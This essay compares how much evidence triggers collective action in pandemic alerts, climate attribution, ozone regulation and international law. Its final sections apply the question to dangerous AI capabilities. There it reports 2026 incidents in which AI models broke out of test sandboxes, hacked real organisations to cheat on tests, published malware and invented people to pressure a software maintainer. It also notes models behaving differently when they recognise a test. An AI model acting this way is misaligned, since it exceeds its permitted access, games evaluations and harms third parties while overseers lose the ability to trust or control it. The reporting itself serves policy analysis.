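When the only choice is whether to declare an emergency, a committee has to give one answer to several questions. The COVID-19 committee complained about this in January 2020 and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. Stocking's panel had made a similar recommendation after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. An intermediate level would have let WHO signal concern about Ebola in the DRC in October 2018 without appearing to call for a worldwide response. The decision might also have become less political, since officials could have issued a warning without using the word "emergency".

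Defenders of a single alarm say people need one signal to organise around. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which promotes developing tests, treatments and vaccines within 100 days of an emergency, began counting the days from the 2026 declaration, according to its *Day Zero* (2026). With five alert levels, researchers, funders and regulators might each start work at a different one.

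Experience with graded alarms is not encouraging. The WHO's influenza phases in 2009 measured how far the virus had spread, but the public took a move to a higher phase to mean that the disease had become more severe. For COVID-19, an intermediate alarm in January 2020 would have brought the warning forward by a week, but governments that ignored the highest alarm throughout February would probably have ignored a lower one.

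Grading the alarm would not do much to protect the states that report outbreaks, either. In November 2021 South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. WHO's emergency had been in force for nearly two years, so the bans followed the report, not a new emergency declaration. South Africa's government said the world was punishing the country for its skill at sequencing viruses.

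WHO already offers a partial compromise by issuing a single emergency declaration while telling governments how much it concerns them. Its *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) rated the Ebola risk as very high for the DRC, high for Uganda and its region, and low for the rest of the world, and gave each group of countries its own recommendations. This is close to what Jeffrey asked of scientists, though attaching rough probabilities to "high" and "low" would be better still.

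Ending an emergency is also difficult. WHO declared one over polio in May 2014, and the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* records a 45th committee meeting in May 2026, after which the Director-General extended the temporary recommendations again. Renewal may well be right each time, since the virus is still a threat, but reviews every three months have not kept a temporary measure from lasting twelve years.

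### Reporting a danger and acting on it

Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify WHO of an event if it answers yes to any two of the four questions in Annex 2. But however strong the evidence, the Regulations don't oblige other states to send money, release vaccine or restrict anything. Article 43 only limits the measures they may take. When WHO declares an emergency, it tells every government that experts are worried, and each government decides for itself how much evidence it needs before acting.

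This division let states agree on when to report an outbreak, even though they would never have agreed on when to close a border. It also lets them report on thin evidence, because a report requires only an investigation.

The weakness is that the two triggers are not really separate. If other governments respond to a report by closing their borders, the reporting state suffers, and a state that expects this will want stronger evidence before it reports. Once cases appear abroad, confidentiality protects it for a few days at most. Some proposals for reporting AI incidents copy the two-yes rule, but the rule depends on restraint from the governments that receive the reports, which would be harder to copy.

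## Did agreement on the causes of climate change produce agreement on action?

Climate change is a good test of whether shared evidence leads to joint action, because governments set up an institution to agree on the evidence and largely succeeded. In 1988 two United Nations agencies created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which recruits scientists to review published research every six or seven years. In 2021 its member governments approved a summary stating that people have warmed the planet. They still disagree about who should cut emissions, by how much and how soon.

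### How scientists find the cause of a trend

Climate scientists have no second Earth to experiment on, so they run climate models with one cause at a time, such as greenhouse gases alone, or volcanoes and the sun. Each cause produces a different pattern, known as a fingerprint. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Researchers then look for the mix of fingerprints that best matches the observations:

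observed change = β₁ × greenhouse gas pattern + β₂ × other human pattern + β₃ × natural pattern + random variation

If β₁ is clearly above zero, scientists have detected the greenhouse gas pattern. If its uncertainty range also includes 1, the observed change is about as large as the models predicted, and scientists can attribute part of that change to greenhouse gases. A range of 0.8 to 1.2 would pass both tests, and a range of −0.3 to 0.9 would fail both.

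The method relies heavily on the models. *Human Influence on the Climate System* (Eyring, Gillett and colleagues, 2021) explains that if a model understates how much the climate varies on its own, random variation can look like a fingerprint. A model's match with past warming also counts for less if modellers tuned it to reproduce that warming.

In their IPCC chapter, Eyring and colleagues give a best estimate of 1.07°C for the warming people caused between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C. Measured warming was 0.9°C to 1.2°C, and the sun and volcanoes changed the temperature by at most 0.1°C either way. The contribution of each human cause is less certain. Greenhouse gases probably added 1.0°C to 2.0°C, while other human influences, mainly polluting particles that reflect sunlight, offset up to 0.8°C of that.

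### How scientists link one heatwave to warming

Heatwaves happened before people changed the climate, so scientists usually ask how much more likely warming has made them. They estimate the probability of an event in today's climate and compare it with the probability in a modelled climate without human influence. Stott, Karoly and Zwiers (2017), in *Is the choice of statistical paradigm critical in extreme event attribution studies?*, trace this approach to a 2003 proposal by the physicist Myles Allen.

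If the yearly chance of a certain kind of heatwave has risen from 1% (P0) to 4% (P1), the probability ratio, P1/P0, is 4, and the fraction of attributable risk, 1 − P0/P1, is 75%. A century in today's climate would bring about four such heatwaves instead of one, so three in four would be extra, though nobody could identify which ones.

Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues note in *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* (2021) that American plaintiffs can show that a hazard "more likely than not" caused their injury by showing that it doubled the risk (a risk ratio of 2, or an attributable fraction of 50%). In 2004 Peter Stott and others concluded with more than 90% confidence that human influence had at least doubled the likelihood of a European summer as hot as that of 2003.

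The role scientists attribute to climate change in an extreme event also depends on whether they are explaining its severity or its likelihood. One team found that warming had substantially raised the chance of the 2010 Russian heatwave, and another found that its severity had mainly natural causes. Both can be right, because a degree of warming accounts for only a small part of a heatwave ten degrees above normal but can still make a record several times more likely.

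### Which mistake should scientists risk?

Many attribution studies start by assuming that human influence had no effect, and reject that assumption only if it would make the data very improbable. This guards against false alarms, but a real effect can fail the test if the records are short or model results differ. Models simulate rising heat and moisture fairly consistently but are much less reliable on changes in winds and storm tracks, so storm studies often end without a clear result. The public may take this to mean that warming had no effect.

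Some scientists therefore prefer a storyline approach, in which they take the weather pattern as given and ask how much worse warming made the event. After a huge snowstorm hit the eastern United States in February 2010, for example, they would ask how much extra snow fell because warmer air holds more moisture, rather than whether warming had made such storms more common. This approach doesn't require a model to predict storm tracks.

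In *Climate Change Attribution* (2018), the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and the historian Naomi Oreskes argue that storylines may overstate the human contribution and that methods that estimate probabilities may understate it. They argue that scientists should weigh both errors and choose a method for each case, and that scientists who use only the probability method would miss real effects.

Stott and colleagues had already answered similar criticism from other climate scientists, some of whom wanted to reverse the burden of proof by assuming human influence unless the evidence rules it out. Those critics compared climate scientists to drug companies, which must disprove that their products do harm. Stott and colleagues replied that local changes can contradict global expectations. Warmer air generally brings heavier rain, but winters in southwestern Australia have become drier. A planner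 there who relied on the global pattern might have spent money on flood defences instead of water storage. Stott and colleagues accepted that assuming human influence could suit some international policymakers, who care about the global pattern.

They and others had also warned that a method which always finds some human influence could exaggerate it. García-Portela and Maraun (2023), in *Overstating the effects of anthropogenic climate change?*, respond that storylines don't necessarily exaggerate human influence and can even understate it. If warming makes a type of storm more frequent as well as wetter, a study that takes the storm as given counts only the extra rain. They add that the probability method depends on the same unreliable simulations of winds, so it isn't necessarily more cautious.

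Both methods seem worth keeping because they serve different users. An engineer sizing a storm drain needs to know how often heavy rain will come, while an insurer may want to know how much warming added to a particular flood.

The choice of standard can matter as much as the choice of method. Lloyd and colleagues describe a 2019 review of tropical cyclones by Thomas Knutson and others. Under the usual strict standard, the reviewers had low confidence that people had affected cyclone intensity in any ocean basin. When they asked what the same evidence showed to be more likely than not, ten of the 11 concluded that the strongest cyclones had become more intense since the early 1980s, and eight concluded that human influence had contributed.

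Lloyd and colleagues want the IPCC to use "more likely than not" routinely, because civil courts use that standard. This would help judges, but it would still give every reader the same standard. If the IPCC stated probabilities instead, as Jeffrey advised, a court could check whether a probability exceeds 50%, and a coastal planner could act on a 20% chance.

### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

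The IPCC partly follows Jeffrey's advice. Its likelihood terms stand for probability ranges, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. It uses a separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, to rate how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. It generally gives a likelihood only when confidence is high.

| Report | What it concluded | Probability |
|---|---|---|
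| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on climate | None given |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years | At least 66% |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century | At least 90% |
| 2013 | It is extremely likely that people caused more than half of the warming from 1951 to 2010 | At least 95% |
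| 2021 | It is unequivocal that people have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | None, stated as fact |

The statements are not strictly comparable, because "unequivocal" applies to the claim that people have caused warming, which is easier to establish than the claim that they caused most of it. Still, if the lower limits of the stated probabilities are taken at face value, the odds that people were the main cause rose from about 2 to 1 in 2001 to 19 to 1 in 2013. That increase implies new evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about ten.

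The IPCC's later reports added a lot of evidence about the cause of warming, but it should have changed few decisions. A government willing to act on a 20% probability already had enough evidence about the cause in 2001, and the later reports mattered only to governments that wanted to be at least two-thirds sure. These probabilities also concern the cause of past warming. A government deciding what to spend needs to know how much damage further warming will do to its own people, which is much less certain.

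### Why governments approve every line

Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments also help define the questions and review drafts, while experts remain responsible for the evidence. (The UN's scientific panel on AI works more independently of governments and reports every year.)

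Governments find it hard to disown findings they have approved. Saudi Arabia and Russia, which both export oil, were among the governments that accepted the word "unequivocal" in 2021. Courts and other institutions also give weight to the approved findings.

The drawback is that any determined government can weaken or delay a sentence. At the 1995 approval meeting, scientists proposed calling the human influence on climate "appreciable". Saudi Arabia and Kuwait led the objections, and the meeting settled on "discernible". In 2014 governments cut much of the text on international cooperation from the summary on reducing emissions, along with figures that grouped emissions by countries' income. The figures stayed in the full report. Governments could accept findings about the cause of warming more easily than findings that suggested who should pay.

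Government approval can also change the chapters that the summary is based on. The IPCC (2021) listed changes to its scientists' chapters for consistency with the approved summary. These included replacing "medium" with "intermediate", which is harmless, but critics can still point out that scientists edited their chapters to match a text that governments had negotiated.

In October 2026, governments meeting in Addis Ababa failed for the sixth time to agree on when to publish the next three reports of the present cycle (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three in 2028, in time for the second global stocktake, the Paris climate agreement's five-yearly review of collective progress. India, China, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya resisted that schedule. They argued that more time would protect scientific rigour, ease the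 burden of review and let more countries take part (Basu, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, 2026).

These concerns are reasonable because the IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025 and a small ministry may have few people who can review thousands of pages. But a government that wanted to keep the reports out of the stocktake would use the same arguments. One way to tell the difference would be to offer poorer countries money and staff for the review and see which governments still objected.

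*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables considered in Addis Ababa. All four would publish the report on climate science in April or May 2028, but the proposed dates for the report on cutting emissions run from September 2028 to July 2029. The timetables suggest that governments have nearly agreed on when to publish the evidence about causes, and that their dispute is about when to publish the evidence on what to do.

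On 4 December 2026 the IPCC's member governments approved a budget for 2027, which avoided a shutdown, but deferred talks on the timetable for its seventh assessment report (AR7) until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group writing the climate science report, said the IPCC could continue its work only "under very difficult conditions".

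### The treaty came before the proof

Governments signed a climate treaty before scientists had attributed global warming to human activity. In 1990 the IPCC said in its first report that scientists would probably need a decade or more to detect unequivocally that the greenhouse effect had strengthened. Two years later governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. Its Article 3.3 contains a precaution clause in almost the same words as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration.

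The precaution clause was easy to accept because it did not commit any country to a particular cut in emissions. The convention set rich countries a non-binding goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. American emissions rose by more than a tenth over the decade.

Binding limits were much harder to agree on. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would bind rich countries without also binding developing ones. These objections were about economic cost and whether other states would act, so another study showing that humans were warming the climate could not have answered them. Negotiators adopted the Kyoto Protocol that December, with binding targets for rich countries only, and the United States never ratified it.

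When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the IPCC had already concluded that human influence was "extremely likely" to be the main cause of warming. The governments' pledges still differed in kind as well as in size. The European Union promised to cut its emissions at least 40% below the 1990 level by 2030. The United States promised a cut of 26 to 28% from the 2005 level by 2025. China said its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and India promised to emit less per unit of economic output, which allowed its total emissions to grow.

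Under the threshold rule, agreement on causes need not produce agreement on action. Even if the danger were certain, a state should act only if the measure would cost it less than the harm it would avoid. In 2015 India emitted less than two tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the United States about 16, so an equal percentage cut would have required India, a poor country, to give up much of its growth for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. Any one country's cut also mainly benefits people elsewhere, so a country that acts alone avoids little harm to itself.

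Agreement on the causes probably helped somewhat. Nearly every state made a pledge under the Paris Agreement, which might not have happened if the causes had still been in serious doubt. But the Paris Agreement also let each government choose its own target, and the cost of solar power fell by about 85% between 2010 and 2019. These changes happened too close together to tell how much the evidence contributed. Even so, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990.

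### Why ozone was different

The ozone layer shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying this layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. Some researchers blamed CFCs, but others suspected changes in winds or solar activity.

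Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to halve the use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s, before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Research aircraft were still flying from Chile into the hole to test theories of its cause. Two weeks after the signing, the scientists announced strong evidence that CFCs were responsible. They had found that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide, a product of CFC breakdown, was high.

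The Montreal Protocol also requires its parties to reassess its limits at least every four years, using reviews by expert panels. They can then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party without a new round of ratification. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for rich countries. By 2022 the parties had phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls.

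Cost explains much of the difference. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Cass Sunstein compared estimates of each treaty's costs and benefits for the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency had put the cost of the Montreal Protocol at $21 billion and its benefits, mostly avoided skin cancers, at $3,575 billion. Joining was therefore worthwhile if the chance of getting those benefits was above about 0.6%, so the American government had no reason to wait for the aircraft measurements. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, cutting its own would have brought the United States benefits of $1,363 billion.

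Sunstein used economists' estimate that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. On those figures, joining would have been a bad bargain even if the science had been certain. The figures are open to dispute, since later studies have often found greater damage from warming. The benefits were small partly because Kyoto left most of the world's future emissions unrestricted. But any estimate close to these would explain why more proof of the cause did not lead the United States to join.

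Substitutes mattered too, though in 1987 industry did not yet have good ones for every use. The American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had cut back its research into alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as a treaty became more probable. CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales. American producers faced possible restrictions at home, so they preferred a treaty that would also restrict their European competitors. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supplied most of the world's energy and nearly all the revenue of many companies and some governments.

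Industry's position was therefore partly a result of expected regulation, so it cannot fully explain why governments regulated. The modest limits of 1987 gave companies a reason to invest in substitutes, which made the stricter limits of 1990 and 1992 cheaper to meet. Evidence helped at this stage. In March 1988, days after a large scientific review blamed CFCs for the loss of ozone, DuPont announced it would stop making them. The review might have had less effect on a company with no alternative to sell.

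### What the World Court said in 2025

In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, came closer to answering how much evidence obliges a state to act, a question trade tribunals never had to decide. The judges had met privately with IPCC scientists in November 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*, and they treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science. They did not have to choose between rival experts, as trade panels had in the hormone disputes, because governments had already approved the IPCC's main findings.

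The Court held unanimously that every state has a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a risk of such harm is enough to trigger this duty. A state must act with due diligence, which means making a serious effort, and it can breach the duty without intending harm. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, explains that the required effort increases with the probability and seriousness of the harm. It also depends on each state's capabilities. The threshold rule uses roughly the same quantities, except that the Court counts harm to everyone, while a state following its own interests would count only harm to itself.

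Precaution helps determine what diligence requires, so a government cannot ignore plausible signs of serious risk just because the science is incomplete. The Court also rejected the argument that states may pledge whatever they like under the Paris Agreement. Each pledge must reflect the state's highest possible ambition, and together the pledges must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. But the Court did not divide the effort among states, so a government can still argue that others should do more.

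The Court required stronger evidence before a state must pay compensation. An injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between another state's wrongful conduct and its loss. The Court separated two questions, whether climate change caused the event and how far a particular state is responsible for the damage. Science can help with both, but judges must decide the second question case by case.

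Suppose warming has raised the yearly chance of a flood from 1% to 4%, and one state produced a tenth of the emissions behind that warming. The attributable fraction of 75% would help to answer the first question. To answer the second, a court would still have to decide which of that state's emissions breached its duty, and how much of the flood damage resulted from those emissions alone. The judges said this would be harder than tracing local pollution to its source, but not impossible.

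The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, but Foster notes that general international law still binds it. According to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), a state outside the climate treaties must show that its policies meet its duties. But advisory opinions are not binding, and the United States has not accepted the Court's general jurisdiction since the 1980s, so other states cannot easily make it show this.

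## What can today's evidence about dangerous AI capabilities establish?

Climate scientists could check their models against more than a century of temperature records. Researchers who study dangerous AI capabilities have a few years of tests, a small number of experiments with human participants and, since July 2026, several cases in which AI models attacked real computer systems without permission.

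### Four kinds of evidence

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and record how well it does. An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a dangerous or related task with and without AI help. An incident is an event that nobody staged as a test, such as a criminal using a model to write malicious software. Forecasts and arguments are about things nobody has seen yet. They range from extending a trend in test scores to reasoning about what a more capable system would do.

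The table roughly shows how the imaginary states A and B might treat each kind of evidence. State A gives up little by restricting AI and needs little evidence, while state B gives up a lot and needs more.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | Who would probably accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | A model can do a task under test conditions | Whether anyone could do harm with that ability in practice | A, and B if its own testers got the same result |
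| Uplift study | How much AI help changes what people achieve | Effects too small for the study to detect, and the effect of newer models | Both, if the effect is large |
| Incident | Something happened at least once | How often it would happen elsewhere | Both, though B may blame the circumstances |
| Forecast or argument | Which dangers to look for | Whether the danger will appear | A, for cheap measures |

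B may also distrust whoever produced the evidence. Capability evaluations have an advantage here because B's experts can often run the same test on the same model. Nobody can rerun an incident exactly, and repeating a large uplift study takes months.

### Can AI help a novice make a virus?

Most published tests of AI and biology ask models to answer questions, so they don't show whether a beginner could use the answers in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial to address this. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked for 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models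 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions on how to reach them. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval is very wide, ranging from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

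AI users did better on some secondary measures. In growing cells, the task where AI seemed to help most, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the difference was just short of statistical significance. AI users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of AI users than of the others reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

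The trial was too small for the success rates that occurred. The researchers planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

The likelihood ratio shows how much the result should change a government's estimate. If AI doubled a novice's odds of finishing, a split of four successes to five would be about 0.4 times as probable as if AI made no difference. A government that had given the doubling a 25% chance should therefore lower its estimate to about 12%. If A and B feared this doubling, B would stop worrying because 12% is below its 20% threshold, but the estimate would still be far above A's threshold of 2%.

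The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that could bias its results in either direction. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some tasks. But participants were beginners at using AI as well as at biology. Two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The models tested are also now well over a year old.

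### Two answers to two different questions

Anthropic was one of the companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out a danger. In May, about a month before the trial began, it released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy required these safeguards for any model it could not show to be well below a set level of danger.

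Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives the evidence behind this caution. In one experiment, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Biodefence experts gave much higher marks to those who used Claude 4 models than to those who used only the internet. Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot found no benefit from AI, but it involved only eight people. The company then helped pay for a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that funded the trial by Hong and colleagues.

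Opus 4 was among the models in that trial, but the null result doesn't show that Anthropic was too cautious. The trial's main test didn't show that AI helped, but the result leaves room for a 2.6-fold benefit, so it doesn't show that the model was safe either. Anthropic hadn't been able to show that itself. A government that requires proof of danger would therefore not restrict the model, while one that requires proof of safety would keep the safeguards.

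Anthropic's choice looks reasonable because the safeguards were cheap. They added a moderate amount of computing and occasionally blocked legitimate questions.

### How big a step was Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations. They used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Others doubted that the model was special. In May, *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, 2026) described outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as powerful.

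The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours, and it did so in three of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-protected target.

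*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence on two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and exploiting it to make the software do something it shouldn't. For exploiting flaws, Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Even the low end of the range for Mythos Preview is above the trend, so the jump was probably real.

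The evidence on finding flaws is much harder to interpret. After the model arrived, the number of serious flaws published by twenty-one large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so companies were also spending much more on looking for flaws. Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the extra spending would require knowing what older models would have found with the same money.

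A small piece of evidence suggests that older models would also have found many flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one further flaw, which was minor, and raised four false alarms. Curl is an extreme case, since few programs have had so much scrutiny. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

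Governments could issue a warning without settling this argument. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) explains that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep these abilities from attackers. Both skills that Epoch AI separated give organisations a reason to fix their software faster. The size of the jump matters more to a government deciding whether to restrict a model, because a rival three months behind will soon make the restriction pointless.

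### When tests reached real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and hacked into another company to cheat on a security test. Nobody had told them to do this. In *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called the incident the first publicly known case of its kind.

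Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests. It reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) and found a fourth in August. In all four, the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the real internet. In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

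In July Anthropic treated the incidents as mostly operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was simulated. Anthropic (2026) revised this judgment in September, after its researchers altered the record of the Mythos 5 case to make it clearer that the setting was real. The model usually attacked anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own explanations. It also acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not warned of misbehaviour this severe.

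AISI had a similar incident during the same weeks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its testers ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs a model acted against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, although it made only 43 of the runs. In the worst case, the model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to put pressure on the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' hacking filters off. It found no resulting harm.

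AISI could not say how likely such behaviour was under other conditions, or how far the models had believed the scenario was fictional. In an October follow-up, it reported that when testers replayed the scenario, telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Anthropic said in response to the August report that the case showed the need for a broader conversation about testing capable models safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

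The incidents are poor evidence of how often models misbehave. Anthropic's widest search covered 481 million transcripts and found only the same four serious cases, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. The incidents are much better evidence against the claim that a model will attack a real target only if told to, because a single well-documented exception disproves it.

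State B could still argue that better-run tests would have prevented all of this. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a similar point. Martin distinguishes OpenAI's models, which found a way out, from Anthropic's and Meta's, which testers had accidentally connected to the internet, and from AISI's, which had access on purpose. Martin thinks the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests as they ran. This is a fair criticism of the testers, but it does not explain why the models used the opportunity, which is what would worry state A.

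Criminal misuse is a different sort of incident, one that does not depend on test design. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) collects cases the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. These cases show that people try to misuse AI, but not how many succeed unnoticed or use a model whose developer doesn't monitor for misuse.

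### Why test results mislead

Scores depend on how hard the testers try. In AISI's simulated attack, Mythos Preview got further as testers let it generate more text, up to the largest amount they allowed, and AISI expected it to improve beyond that. Scores also depend on how testers count repeated attempts. A model that completes an attack three times in ten scores 30% if testers report its average, but it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Some developers report the average and others report the chance of at least one success, which is the more accurate measure of what a criminal could do if able to keep trying unnoticed.

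AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes testing what a model will do from testing what it can do. Tests of what a model will do have a further problem because, as Bengio and colleagues warned, a model may behave well when it recognises a test. The 2026 incidents suggest that a model may also behave badly because it thinks it is in a test. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a safe simulation and found that Mythos 5 did serious harm in about 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models attacked only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

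The same model can also look ordinary or exceptional depending on the tests. An easy test can't show which of two models is better if both get nearly full marks. According to Epoch AI, many of the tests that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were too easy to separate them, and harder ones later showed a clear gap.

Some of the disagreement came from comparing different versions of the model under one name. An early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. AISI's first published tests found that the model could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment. Within weeks, the stronger version completed it in three of ten attempts, so a government relying only on the first result would have underestimated the model.

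These errors can bias results in either direction. Weak effort and easy tests make a model look less dangerous than it is, while practice networks without defenders make it look more dangerous. A careful government therefore has to check how each test was run, rather than just adding a safety margin to every score.

### Forecasts and arguments

Forecasters have recently been wrong in both directions. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the hacking ability of AI models was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, and that nobody yet knew whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

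In biology the forecasts were too high. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the central tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Both groups did much worse, and the predicted gap between them did not appear. Two examples are too few to prove a pattern, but a difference between biology and hacking makes sense, because hacking takes place entirely on a computer, while a novice in a laboratory still has to keep cells alive.

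For the gravest dangers, such as AI systems escaping human control on a large scale, arguments are still the main evidence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is a review led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. Chinese institutes wrote most of it, though it does not speak for any state. It ranks crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing risks because these have already caused considerable harm. It treats catastrophic risks as poorly understood, but still recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It is therefore possible to give most weight to harms already seen and still take precautions against others.

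### Does asking for evidence first delay the rules that would produce it?

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of the most capable AI models, arguing that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". That month Bommasani, Arora and colleagues had argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence of risk, because laws written without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. The trial by Hong and colleagues measured this by comparing AI users with internet users.

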